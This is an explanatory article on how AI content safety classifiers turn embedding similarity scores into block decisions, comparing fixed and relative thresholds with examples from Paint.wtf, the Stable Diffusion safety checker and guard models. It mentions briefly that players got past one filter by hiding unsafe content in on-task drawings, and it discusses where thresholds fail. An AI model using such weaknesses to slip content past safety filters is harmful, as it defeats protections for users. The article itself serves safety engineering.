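# Relative and absolute thresholds in AI content safety classifiers

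## Two ways to turn a similarity score into a decision

A content safety classifier is a program that determines whether a service shows or withholds material, such as an uploaded picture or a chatbot's draft answer. Many work in two steps. A model first computes a score for how closely the material resembles something harmful, and a rule, often a single line of code, then turns that score into a decision to block or allow.

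The rule can use an absolute or a relative threshold. An absolute threshold compares the score with a fixed number. A relative threshold compares it with a second score, which measures how closely the material resembles something else, often the user's intended task. The two thresholds can disagree about the same picture, and they misjudge different people's work.

### Embeddings, cosine similarity and CLIP

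The scores come from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model uses to represent images or texts, so that similar items get similar lists. Google's *Embeddings*, a page from its machine-learning course, illustrates this by placing dishes on two made-up axes, one for how much a dish resembles a sandwich and one for how much it resembles a dessert. A hot dog might be at (0.2, −0.5) and an apple strudel at (0.5, 0.3). Real embeddings have far more axes (often 256, 512 or 1,024 for words), and people can rarely tell what any one of them represents.

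Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. Multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the hot dog and the strudel it is about −0.16, so the angle between their embeddings is slightly wider than a right angle.

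CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in January 2021, places images and texts in one shared space, so a developer can compute the cosine similarity between a picture and a sentence. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes CLIP's training on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Each training step raised the cosine similarity of the true pairs in a batch and lowered that of the more than one billion wrong pairings.

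The trained model can sort pictures into categories it never had labelled examples for, which is called zero-shot classification. It embeds the picture and a short text for each category, then picks the category whose text is most similar to the picture. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, this method classified 76.2% of images correctly without using any of the collection's 1.28 million training examples.

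A developer can easily build a safety filter this way, without gathering thousands of harmful pictures. They write a description of the harmful concept and measure how similar each upload is to it. The wording of the description matters. Radford and colleagues raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points just by writing "A photo of a" before each label. They note that captions in the training data are seldom single words.

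Anyone who sets a threshold has to know that even a good match between a picture and a text scores far below 1 in practice, although cosine similarity can in theory run from −1 to 1. *CLIPScore* (2021), which presents a method for grading image captions with CLIP, found no negative similarity in any of four collections of captions. It reports a usual range of roughly 0 to 0.4, in a footnote that *Faster Diffusion* (2023) quotes, and multiplies every score by 2.5 to bring the range closer to 0 to 1.

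Part of the reason is the modality gap. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes how CLIP's image and text embeddings tend to occupy separate regions of the shared space, so a picture and its perfect caption still sit some way apart. The training objective also doesn't set the absolute level of the scores. It rewards a true pair for scoring higher than the wrong pairs in its batch, and adding the same amount to every similarity in the batch would leave that reward unchanged. Training therefore doesn't tie a score of 0.25 to any particular degree of resemblance.

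### What a filter can get wrong

Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses a spam filter to explain classification errors. If a model scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51, both go to the spam folder at a threshold of 0.5, but only the first does at 0.95. A "positive" is an item the filter flags, so a false positive is a harmless item it blocks, and a false negative is a harmful item it lets through.

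Two rates summarise the errors. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter blocks. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks. Writing TP and FP for the numbers of true and false positives, and TN and FN for the true and false negatives:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Raising a threshold generally lowers both the share of harmful content caught and the share of harmless content wrongly blocked, so someone has to choose a balance between them. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to that choice when harm is rare. If 1% of uploads are harmful, a filter that blocks nothing is 99% accurate, a problem Google warns about in its definitions of these measures.

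Unlike the spam model's output, CLIP's cosine similarity is not a probability. A spam score of 0.75 is supposed to mean a 75% chance of spam, but a similarity of 0.25 between a picture and "a drawing of nudity" does not mean a 25% chance that the picture is obscene.

### The two rules

Call the similarity between the content and a description of a harmful concept the harm score, s_h. Call the similarity between the content and the user's task the task score, s_t. The two rules are then:

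- **Absolute threshold:** block if s_h > τ, where τ is a fixed number, which developers ideally choose by testing the filter on labelled examples.
- **Relative threshold:** block if s_h > s_t + m, where m is a margin by which the harm score must exceed the task score. With m = 0, the filter blocks whatever resembles the harmful concept more than it resembles the task.

If a filter covers several harmful concepts, s_h can be the highest of their scores. The quantity on the right-hand side of a relative threshold is called the reference. Some filters use a plain description of the kind of content as the reference instead of the task.

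An absolute threshold does not use s_t, so unlike a relative threshold, it also works when there is no task to compare with, such as for a holiday photograph on a social network.

On a graph with the task score on the horizontal axis and the harm score on the vertical axis, the absolute threshold is a horizontal line at height τ, and the relative threshold is a line rising at 45 degrees. With m = 0, the verdicts differ in two regions. Only the relative threshold blocks content when s_t < s_h ≤ τ, meaning that the content resembles the harmful concept weakly and the task even more weakly. Only the absolute threshold blocks content when τ < s_h ≤ s_t, meaning that the content resembles the harmful concept strongly and the task at least as strongly.

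### Paint.wtf

Paint.wtf, a drawing game from early 2021, is an unusually clear example because its developers described both rules in public. Roboflow, a computer-vision company in Des Moines, built it over a weekend with friends at another firm, Booste, shortly after CLIP's release. The game showed players a silly prompt, such as "a raccoon driving a tractor", and they drew the scene in a basic paint program in the browser. Most of the prompts came from a text generator. The game ranked each drawing by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the prompt's. Hayden (2021), in *Notebook*, a column for a local business paper, reported more than 115,000 submissions by 4 February.

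Some players wrote the prompt out in words instead of drawing it. This worked because CLIP's image embeddings also reflect written text. One player who wrote out the raccoon prompt came 81st out of about 10,000. Other players drew images that were not safe for work (NSFW).

Roboflow (2021), in a post by its cofounder Joseph Nelson dated 14 March, describes a relative threshold with no margin. The game automatically censors a drawing if it is closer to "A drawing of nudity" than to the prompt, such as "A drawing of an alien that can teleport". Nelson (2023), in *120k players in a week*, a conference talk about the game, described the same rule, saying that the game blocked an image that was more similar to something unsafe than to the prompt. This design was practical because the game had already computed the task score to rank the drawing and could reuse it as the reference.

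Roboflow's *Zero-Shot Content Moderation with OpenAI's New CLIP Model* (28 March 2021), a post by Matt Brems and Brad Dwyer, describes a fixed threshold. The developers compare each drawing with the text "NSFW" and hide it if the cosine similarity is "larger than some threshold". They also added texts for "racist symbols", "hate speech", "profanity" and "nudity". The post doesn't give the threshold's value. Its descriptions are bare labels, which Radford and colleagues found work less well than caption-like phrases.

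The game may have used the two rules in either order, or both at once for different topics. The post describing the relative threshold came out two weeks before the one describing the absolute threshold, but that doesn't show that the developers switched from one to the other. Roboflow revised the post of 14 March later, since it mentions the 2023 talk, and the passage on moderation could belong to either version. Brems and Dwyer also wrote that they were continually adjusting the moderation.

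The developers dealt with handwriting in much the same way as with nudity. In the version that Roboflow dates to 14 March, a drawing incurs a penalty if it is closer to "An image that contains handwriting" than to the prompt. The post of 28 March gives a formula instead:

score = cos(image, prompt) − cos(image, written letters)

This is the same comparison in graded form. The score falls smoothly as the drawing gets closer to written letters, and turns negative exactly when the drawing is closer to them than to the prompt. Nelson warned that the penalty needed careful tuning, because some very good drawings contained harmless text. One player, for example, had put "the world's most fabulous monster" on the cover of *Vogue*.

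In the talk, Nelson said that blocking drawings closer to unsafe content than to the prompt had "worked pretty well", but that players then got around it by drawing the prompt and sneaking something else into the picture. Neither the posts nor the talk includes a recall or false positive rate. Two players described possible false positives in *Artist's Statement*, a MetaFilter thread from February 2021. They wrote that the game had marked their drawings of a shark that refuses to eat fish as NSFW or possibly NSFW, though one admitted that the drawing didn't look much like a shark. These reports are anecdotal, and nobody in the thread knew which rule the game was applying at the time.

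A filter can combine absolute and relative thresholds. *Zero-Shot Defense Against Toxic Images via Inherent Multimodal Alignment in LVLMs* (2025) introduces SafeCLIP, which compares an image with descriptions of seven unwanted categories, including blood, guns and cigarettes, and one neutral category. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (Kim, Kwack et al., 2026) adapts SafeCLIP as a baseline for its own system. The adapted version flags an image only if its highest harmful score exceeds both a fixed threshold of 0.6, which is the absolute condition, and the score of the neutral category, which is the relative one. That paper's accuracy figures don't isolate the effect of either condition, because a flag only adds a safety instruction to the query for a larger model, which makes the final decision.

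The 0.6 needs a closer look, since hardly any image reaches a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a text. Kim and colleagues list a softmax with a scale of 100 among the settings. A softmax is a formula that converts a set of similarities into shares that add up to 1, and 0.6 makes sense as one of those shares. Take the simplest case, with one harmful text and one neutral text whose similarity to the image is s_n. The harmful text's share is

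1 / (1 + e^(−100(s_h − s_n)))

and this exceeds 0.6 exactly when s_h − s_n > ln(1.5)/100, or about 0.004. A threshold that looks absolute in the code is, in terms of the underlying similarities, a relative threshold with a tiny margin. To tell which kind of rule a filter uses, one has to check what the fixed number applies to. In everything that follows, s_h and s_t are plain cosine similarities.

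### Four drawings

Four invented drawings from a game like Paint.wtf illustrate the difference, with the absolute threshold set at τ = 0.25 and the relative one at m = 0.

Drawing A is a skilled, harmless picture of the prompt. Drawing B is also harmless, but clumsy. Drawing C follows the prompt but also contains something harmful, a trick that Nelson's players discovered. Drawing D has the same harmless content as A, but is made in a medium that raises all CLIP similarities, so both of its scores are 0.06 higher than A's.

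| Drawing | Task score (s_t) | Harm score (s_h) | Absolute, τ = 0.25 | Relative, m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: skilled, harmless | 0.31 | 0.20 | Allow | Allow |
| B: clumsy, harmless | 0.19 | 0.20 | Allow | Block (wrong) |
| C: on task, harmful | 0.32 | 0.29 | Block | Allow (wrong) |
| D: harmless, different medium | 0.37 | 0.26 | Block (wrong) | Allow |

The task scores are realistic for the game. Nelson's post gives 0.15 to 0.40 as the common range. Roboflow (2021), in a July post by Dwyer, found that the top score averaged 0.370 across the 21 prompts with at least 1,000 submissions, and that the best score in the whole game was 0.460. The developers published no harm scores, so the ones used here are guesses within the same range.

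On these settings, the relative threshold makes two mistakes, a false positive on B and a false negative on C. The absolute threshold makes one, a false positive on D. These counts are weak evidence about which design is better, because they depend heavily on the settings. If τ is raised to 0.27, the absolute threshold classifies all four drawings correctly. But if a copy of C were made in a medium that lowers both scores by 0.06, its harm score would fall to 0.23, and the absolute threshold would miss it whether τ was 0.25 or 0.27.

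The relative threshold has less room to improve on this set. B's harm score is 0.01 above its task score, and C's is 0.03 below. Any margin low enough to catch C would have to be negative and would also block B.

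## Setting an absolute threshold

Raising τ from 0.25 to 0.27 removed the absolute threshold's only mistake on the four drawings. That was easy to see because the drawings were labeled. To choose τ for real uploads, a developer has to test the filter on content that people have already judged.

### Finding τ from labelled examples

The developer first writes a description of each harmful concept, phrased like a caption to suit CLIP, and then keeps the wording fixed. "Nudity" and "a drawing of nudity" give different scores for the same picture, so a threshold τ chosen for one may not suit the other.

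The next step is to collect a labelled sample, which should resemble what users will upload, including harmless work that is clumsy, unfinished or off topic. If all the harmless items in the sample are good drawings, the measured false positive rate will apply only to good drawings.

*ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for clinical software, recommends a procedure for collecting such a sample for any adjustable cutoff. The system starts in "shadow mode", where it records its verdicts but doesn't act on them. Clinicians who did not write the rules then review a sample with extra cases from near the cutoff. The framework suggests at least a few hundred cases for each clinical pathway and unit, but doesn't present this as a universal sample size.

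The extra cases near the threshold τ are useful because small changes to τ affect only items near it. However, including these cases distorts the error rates unless the developer corrects for them. If the sample contains half of the items near τ but only 1% of the others, each of the others in the sample has to count 50 times as much as an item near τ when calculating the error rates.

Annotators often disagree about the labels. In *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), three annotators labelled 12,932 potentially unsafe images with a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two annotators in *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) agreed on 88.53% of 2,250 images, and the researchers discarded the rest. Discarding them probably makes a filter look better than it is, since images that people disagree on are likely to be hard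 for the filter too. *ClinGuard* keeps the disagreements as evidence that the rules are underspecified.

The developer then scores every item and calculates recall and the false positive rate at many values of τ. Plotting one against the other gives a curve where each point is a possible threshold. Each harmful concept needs its own curve and its own τ, and false positives accumulate across concepts. For example, a filter might check for 17 concepts, with each check wrongly blocking 1% of harmless items. If these errors are independent, the filter wrongly blocks 1 − 0.99¹⁷, or about 16%, of harmless items.

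The last step is to test the threshold on fresh data. When a threshold is chosen as the best of many on one sample, its error rates on that sample tend to be too low, because the choice partly reflects chance. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which concerns image classification in general, deals with this by fixing at most 21 candidate thresholds before using any calibration labels. For each candidate, it calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate among the items the threshold accepts. It then picks the candidate that accepts the most items among those whose bound is below the target. The bounds hold for all the candidates at once, so they remain valid after the choice.

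Correcting for a choice among several candidate thresholds requires more data. Suppose a filter allows 300 labelled items and none is harmful. For a single threshold chosen in advance, the 95% upper bound on the harmful share of allowed content is about 1.0%. Splitting the same 5% chance of error equally among 21 candidate thresholds raises the bound for each to about 2.0%.

### What each mistake costs

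The curve shows which combinations of recall and false positives are possible, but choosing one requires a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is. Take an invented set of 10,000 items, of which 100 are harmful, and two candidate thresholds:

| | τ = 0.24 | τ = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 1% |
| Harmful items blocked | 95 | 80 |
| Harmful items missed | 5 | 20 |
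| Harmless items blocked | 495 | 99 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 16% | 45% |

Even at a false positive rate of 5%, most of the blocks are wrong, because harmless items outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1.

Let C_FN be the cost of missing a harmful item and C_FP the cost of blocking a harmless one. The total costs are:

cost at 0.24 = 5 C_FN + 495 C_FP

cost at 0.27 = 20 C_FN + 99 C_FP

The lower threshold prevents 15 misses but adds 396 wrong blocks. It therefore does less total harm only if 15 C_FN > 396 C_FP, meaning that a miss is more than 26.4 times as bad as a wrong block. If a miss is 10 times as bad, the total harm is 545 for the lower threshold and 299 for the higher one, in units of one wrong block. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the totals are 745 and 1,099.

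The break-even ratio depends heavily on how common harmful content is. With π for the harmful share of all items, it is:

(difference in false positive rate / difference in recall) × (1 − π)/π

Here the break-even ratio is (0.04/0.15) × 99 = 26.4. For the same two thresholds, it would be about 266 if only one item in 1,000 were harmful, and 2.4 if one in ten were. A test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items is fine for measuring the two rates, but the developer has to use the real share of harmful items when choosing between thresholds.

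The recall figures are also uncertain. With only 100 harmful items, an observed recall of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 87%. The uncertainty is greater for rare harms, since a random sample may contain very few of them.

Many papers avoid stating costs by using the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of blocks that are correct:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is 0.28 at τ = 0.24 and 0.57 at τ = 0.27, so a developer who maximises it will choose the higher threshold. But if a miss is 50 times as bad as a wrong block, the higher threshold is the worse choice. Maximising F1 still involves an unstated assumption about how bad a miss is relative to a wrong block.

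### When the score is a probability

If the filter outputs a calibrated probability p that an item is harmful, the developer can calculate the threshold directly from the costs. Allowing the item has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Blocking is cheaper when p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 10 times as bad as a wrong block, the filter should block anything with more than a 1/11, or 9.1%, chance of being harmful. If it is 26.4 times as bad, the cutoff is 3.65%. In the worked example, 15 of the 411 items with scores between 0.24 and 0.27 are harmful, which is also 3.65%. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile exactly when enough of the newly blocked items are harmful to justify the wrong blocks.

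A cosine similarity can't go into this formula. The developer would first have to fit a function that converts similarities into probabilities, and then check its calibration on other data. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) compares three ways to set a threshold meant to keep an error rate within a budget, α. In a safety filter, that error rate could be the share of allowed items that are harmful. The "naive" method sets τ = α, which assumes perfect calibration and leaves no margin for a small sample. The second uses labelled data to find the threshold with the fewest false positives among those that met the budget. The third adds a statistical guarantee, with an error level of 10%.

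All of these methods work best with scores that vary smoothly. When nearly every score is at one end of the scale, moving the threshold has little effect. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes a guard model (a model trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe) that compares an embedding of the conversation with two small sets of learned reference embeddings, one safe and one harmful. It averages smoothly over each set instead of using only the closest match, so the resulting probability can take intermediate values. Na did not test the alternative, so it isn't clear how much averaging helps.

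### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

Stable Diffusion, an image generator released openly in 2022, comes with a filter that uses 17 absolute thresholds together. Hugging Face's *safety checker* code computes the cosine similarity between a generated image's CLIP embedding and each of 17 fixed concept embeddings. Each concept has its own threshold, and the checker flags the image if any similarity is above its threshold.

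The checker also has three "special care" concepts, each with its own threshold. Matching one adds 0.01 to the image's scores for all 17 ordinary concepts, which is the same as lowering their thresholds by 0.01, but does not flag the image by itself. For example, if an ordinary concept had a threshold of 0.25, an image with a similarity of 0.245 would normally pass, but the checker would flag it if it also matched a special-care concept. Matching two or three of them has no more effect than matching one.

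According to a comment in the code, raising this adjustment's starting value above zero makes the filter stronger but also more likely to block benign images. A developer can therefore move all the thresholds together without resetting each one.

The model card on Hugging Face describes the numbers for each concept as "hand-engineered" and says that the developers deliberately hid the concepts to make reverse-engineering less likely. Its description of the filter gives no recall or false positive rate. The card also refers to the "class probability" of harmful concepts, although the code compares cosine similarities without converting them to probabilities. In a blog post that goes through the code, Boykis (2022) remarks that content safety still depends very much on human judgment, despite the models' sophistication.

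Independent tests of the checker give quite different results. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), it agreed with the human labels on only 59.0% of 400 generated images, while OpenAI's Moderation API agreed on 89.2%. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* reports an accuracy of 80.22% on 1,992 images, but 1,697 of those images were safe, so a filter that blocked nothing would have scored 85.2%. Accuracy counts a miss and a wrong block as equally bad, so the checker could score lower than that filter and still be useful. We can therefore infer little from the 80.22% about whether its thresholds were good.

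The right threshold also depends on what happens after the filter flags something. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) did not use the checker in its image-editing experiments because of its high false positive rate, but still considered it suitable for warning users and for keeping potentially inappropriate images off the screen. A mistaken warning harms a user less than a misclassified image harms an experiment, so the same threshold can be suitable for warnings but not for experiments.

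### Filters that compare prompts

The same kind of rule can screen text. *Safe-Embed* (Kim, Jung et al., 2024) describes filters that keep a database of embeddings of known unsafe prompts. The system embeds each new prompt with a sentence encoder (a model that turns sentences into embeddings) and blocks it if its similarity to the closest entry is above a fixed threshold. Because this similarity is the harm score, the developer can cover a new kind of harm by adding examples, without training a model.

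A threshold chosen for one encoder may be useless for another. In a comparison of 500 randomly chosen prompts with 500 others, a mix of safe and unsafe, the average similarity was 0.092 with the encoder SBERT-all and 0.721 with ST5-Base. A threshold of 0.5 would be far above the similarity of a typical random pair with SBERT-all, but almost any two prompts would exceed it with ST5-Base, so the filter would block nearly everything.

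They correct for this by rescaling each similarity:

normalised similarity = (similarity − average) / (1 − average)

where the average is the encoder's average for random pairs. A raw similarity of 0.8 becomes 0.78 with SBERT-all but only 0.28 with ST5-Base. This makes encoders easier to compare, though a developer still has to choose the cutoff.

Rescaling doesn't help with harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. Most of the encoders gave similar embeddings to a question about stealing a car and a question about stealing a car in the video game *GTA 4*. *Safe-Embed* also used GPT-4 to turn each of 939 unsafe prompts into five safe ones by changing a few words. The average normalised similarity between an original prompt and its closest safe version ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across the encoders. For SBERT-all, it was 0.682, equivalent to a raw similarity of about 0.71. If the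 original prompts were in a filter's database, a threshold much below 0.71 would block many of these harmless versions, while a higher one would miss more harmful prompts that differ from the stored examples. The paper measured similarities, not the error rates of a working filter, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur in practice.

### FlexGuard and levels of strictness

Services also differ in what they need to block, so a children's app and a forum for adults might use different thresholds on the same score. This only works if a higher score means more serious harm. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard model to give each prompt or answer a risk score from 0 to 100, divided into five bands of 20 points from benign to extreme. A strict service blocks everything from 20 upwards, a moderate one from 40 and a loose one from 60. A service with labelled examples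 of its own can instead try every threshold and keep the one with the best F1, which the paper calls calibrated thresholding.

The researchers had a large language model score existing examples using a detailed rubric. They then shifted the scores to agree better with the original labels, so that safe examples scored between 0 and 40 and unsafe ones between 30 and 100. The guard model learned from these scores, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning that gave larger rewards for smaller errors.

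The test set, FlexBench, has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 answers, half of them benign. These are the average F1 scores across the three levels of strictness, in per cent, along with the lowest of the three for prompts:

| System | Prompts, average | Prompts, lowest | Answers, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 | 80.29 | 76.63 | 78.69 |
| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | 81.78 | 78.26 | 80.29 |
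| Doubao-1.8 | 77.26 | 73.80 | 76.13 |
| GPT-5 | 73.26 | 70.95 | 77.43 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 75.10 | 67.06 | 76.61 |

Doubao-1.8 and GPT-5 are general models that received the rules for each level in their prompt. Qwen3Guard is a guard model trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe", and the researchers tuned a separate threshold on its probability for each level. FlexGuard beat the best competitor by 4.5 percentage points on prompts and 2.9 on answers. Tuning usually helped, but at the moderate level the standard threshold of 40 did about half a point better than the tuned one on both prompts and answers, which shows that the best threshold on a small validation set isn't always the best on new data.

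Most of the improvement came from a better score, which the model learned to produce by being taught how serious each example was. The same base model, trained on plain safe and unsafe labels with a threshold tuned for each level, averaged only 64.31% on prompts. Training it to produce a continuous score made from those same labels raised the average to 64.55%, so a finer scale alone helped very little.

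Comparing F1 scores across levels needs some care because the harmful share of FlexBench falls by design, from 50% at the strict level to 25% at the loose one. This lowers F1 even if a filter's error rates stay the same. For example, a filter with a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 15% at every level would see its F1 drop from 85% to 74%. The change in harmful share could therefore explain part of Qwen3Guard's fall from 83.01% on strict prompts to 67.06% on loose ones.

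The results also show how maximising F1 can go wrong. Another guard model, WildGuard, had an F1 of 66.67% on answers at the strict level and 54.55% at the moderate level. A filter that blocked everything would get exactly these scores when 50% and 37.5% of the items, respectively, are harmful. The tuned thresholds therefore probably blocked everything. If so, no real service could use them, even though no other threshold would have given WildGuard a higher F1.

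### Why a well-chosen threshold can fail

Setting a threshold this way assumes that scores will mean the same in use as they did in testing. Even a small change in CLIP scores matters because they fall in a narrow band (mostly 0.15 to 0.40 for the task scores in Paint.wtf). *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (2022) reports an average image-text similarity of 0.20, with a large overlap between matching and mismatched pairs. The median gap between an image's similarity to the correct text and to the highest-scoring wrong text was 0.005, half the Stable Diffusion checker's special-care adjustment.

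If every score rises by some amount, the effect is the same as lowering τ by that amount. Suppose a developer in the worked example chooses τ = 0.27, and a change in the kind of content then adds 0.03 to all harm scores. The filter now behaves as if τ were 0.24, so it blocks 495 harmless items instead of 99.

Baselines differ between concepts. In *LLM meets Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot One-Class Classification*, Bendou, Pasdeloup and colleagues (2024) used CLIP to decide whether a photograph showed a named thing, such as a finch. They chose the single threshold that worked best on 1,000 tasks built from ImageNet and applied it to six other datasets. It reached a respectable average F1 of 78.81%, but it was far from the best value for some datasets. On pictures of living things, broad categories such as "plants" had lower similarities to their images than narrow ones did. This wasn't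 a safety task, but if the same pattern held in a filter that used one τ for both "violence" and "a man holding a rifle", a τ low enough to catch the first might block far too many harmless pictures under the second. Separate thresholds, as in the Stable Diffusion checker, solve this problem.

They don't solve the problem of drawing D, which the absolute threshold blocked only because of its medium. Other harmless pictures in that medium could also be blocked. A developer who knows the medium can set a separate τ for each one, but this requires a labelled sample for every combination of concept and medium. The appropriate threshold also depends on which part of a picture is scored. For segments cut out of photographs, *Zero-guidance Segmentation Using Zero Segment Labels* (2023) uses a CLIP cutoff of just 0.1, chosen from the scores of correctly labelled segments.

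Qu and colleagues compared real-world images with AI-generated ones, which tended to differ in style and layout. On sexual images, the Stable Diffusion checker's F1 was 0.833 for the real-world images and 0.727 for the generated ones. Another classifier, trained only on AI-generated images, did better on the generated images (0.815) than on the real-world ones (0.692). Neither kind of image was harder for both classifiers, so it seems to matter a great deal how closely a filter's development data resemble the images it later screens. The share of harmful images may also have differed between the two collections, which alone would affect F1.

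*ClinGuard* requires recalibration after any material change to the policies or the model. A new drawing tool or a new group of users could matter as much for a content filter. The share of content that the filter blocks is a useful warning sign because it can be measured without labels. In the worked example, a rise of 0.03 in all scores would increase this share from 1.8% to 5.9%. An increase in harmful uploads from 100 to about 620 in every 10,000 would have the same effect, and distinguishing between the two causes requires a fresh set of labels.

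## Setting a relative threshold

In the worked example, a carefully chosen τ stopped working when all scores rose by 0.03. The same rise wouldn't affect a relative threshold, because s_h and s_t would both rise by 0.03 and their difference would stay the same. That is why the relative threshold allowed drawing D. However, the developer has to find something suitable to compare the harm score with, and a poor choice causes other errors.

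### Choosing a reference and a margin

The first step is to choose the reference. If users have a task, its description is the obvious choice. A service without tasks can use a neutral reference, such as "a drawing", or examples of acceptable content.

The wording of the reference matters as much as the wording of the harmful concept, because CLIP's scores depend on more than meaning. In *Concept Matching with Agent for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024) compared images with sentences of different lengths that all contained the word "cat". Images tended to score higher with the longer sentences whether or not they showed a cat, and single words such as "white" had a large effect. A filter that compares a drawing's scores for "nudity" and "a drawing of an alien that can teleport" may therefore be biased towards the second text, whatever the drawing shows. Giving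 the two texts the same form and a similar length should reduce this bias.

The second step is to choose how to compare the scores. The simplest comparison is the difference, d = s_h − s_t. The third step is to choose the margin m, using the same procedure as for τ but with d in place of the harm score. However, the labelled sample has to contain pairs of content and task, because the same picture has a different d for every task.

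Some tasks are harder to match than others. In the Paint.wtf talk, Nelson singled out "a bumblebee that loves capitalism" as an abstract prompt that challenges CLIP. In an invented example, good drawings of the bumblebee might have a task score of 0.24, while good drawings of "a shark in a barrel" score 0.33. With m = 0, a harmless drawing with a harm score of 0.22 would be 0.11 below the threshold for the shark prompt but only 0.02 below it for the bumblebee prompt. Using the same margin for both would then produce more false positives on the bumblebee prompt, which a developer would notice only by splitting the test results by task.

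One possible correction is to subtract each task's average score from s_t before the comparison. This requires enough submissions to estimate the average, but no labels. However, the developer then has to choose a new margin for the adjusted scores.

### Writing the rule as a probability

CLIP filters often report percentages instead of differences, using the softmax formula. For one harmful text and one task, the harmful text's share is:

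p_h = e^(s_h/T) / (e^(s_h/T) + e^(s_t/T))

T is a positive number called the temperature, which controls how strongly a small difference in similarity affects the shares. Dividing the top and bottom by e^(s_h/T) gives:

p_h = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_h − s_t)/T))

The two scores now appear only as a difference. When they are equal, p_h is exactly 0.5, and when s_h is larger, p_h is above 0.5. So "block if the harmful label gets more than half" is the same rule as "block if s_h > s_t", whatever the temperature. A different cutoff c on the share is the same as a margin:

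p_h > c exactly when s_h − s_t > T ln(c / (1 − c))

The margin therefore depends on the temperature as well as the cutoff. Radford and colleagues let CLIP learn its temperature during training, starting from 0.07. They capped the scaling of the similarities at 100, which means that T could not fall below 0.01. These are the margins for a few cutoffs:

| Cutoff on p_h | Margin at T = 0.01 | Margin at T = 0.07 | Margin at T = 1 |
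|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.004 | 0.028 | 0.405 |
| 0.9 | 0.022 | 0.154 | 2.197 |
| 0.99 | 0.046 | 0.322 | 4.595 |

At T = 1, a cutoff of 0.9 would never block anything, because two cosine similarities can't differ by more than 2. The same cutoff requires only a fairly ordinary margin at T = 0.01, so a developer who copies a cutoff from another filter has to copy the temperature too.

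The share p_h is not a probability of harm. At T = 0.01, harmless drawing B gets a share of 73%, and drawing C, the only harmful one of the four, gets 5%. The share would be a probability only if the picture had to match exactly one of the two texts and CLIP's scores were calibrated for that choice. The developer therefore has to recalibrate p_h on labelled data before applying the cost formula for calibrated probabilities.

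### More than two labels

A filter can also compare the harmful text with a whole list of alternatives. The share becomes

p_h = e^(s_h/T) / Σ e^(s_j/T)

where the sum runs over all K labels, including the harmful one. This is still a relative threshold, with the reference

R = T ln Σ e^(s_j/T)

where the sum now leaves out the harmful label. The filter's condition p_h > c is the same as s_h − R > T ln(c / (1 − c)). The reference R is a kind of soft maximum. It is never lower than the highest of the alternative scores, and exceeds it by at most T ln(K − 1).

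Adding labels can thus change a verdict even if none is a better match. With T = 0.01, a single alternative at 0.20 gives a reference of 0.20, but ten alternatives at 0.20 give 0.223. The reverse happens if a filter adds up the shares of several harmful labels. If 17 harmful labels each have a similarity of 0.20 and one harmless label has 0.22, the harmless label is the best match. But the harmful labels together get 70% of the total, so a filter with a 50% cutoff for their combined share would block the picture.

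A cutoff also has to suit the number of labels. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) had CLIP label photographs of members of the US Congress from a list of 300 occupations. At a cutoff of 4%, the most probable labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. An even split among 300 labels would give each 0.33%, so a label could pass the lower cutoff with about 1.5 times the average share.

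### When no label fits

A softmax divides 100% among the listed labels, so one has to come first even if every label is wrong. Similarities of 0.12 and 0.10 produce the same shares as 0.32 and 0.30. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a picture of a tree that CLIP classifies as a bird because it can only output one of a fixed set of categories.

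OpenAI found a more troubling example when it tested CLIP on 10,000 photographs of faces from FairFace, a dataset that covers a range of ages and seven racial categories. CLIP had to choose one of 21 labels for each face. Fourteen combined a racial category with a gender, three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"), and four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"). The researchers then repeated the test with one more label, "child". Radford and colleagues report the share of each age group that CLIP put in the crime-related or non-human categories, and Agarwal and colleagues give the same results, including those for the youngest children:

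| Age | Original labels | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30.3% | 2.3% |
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
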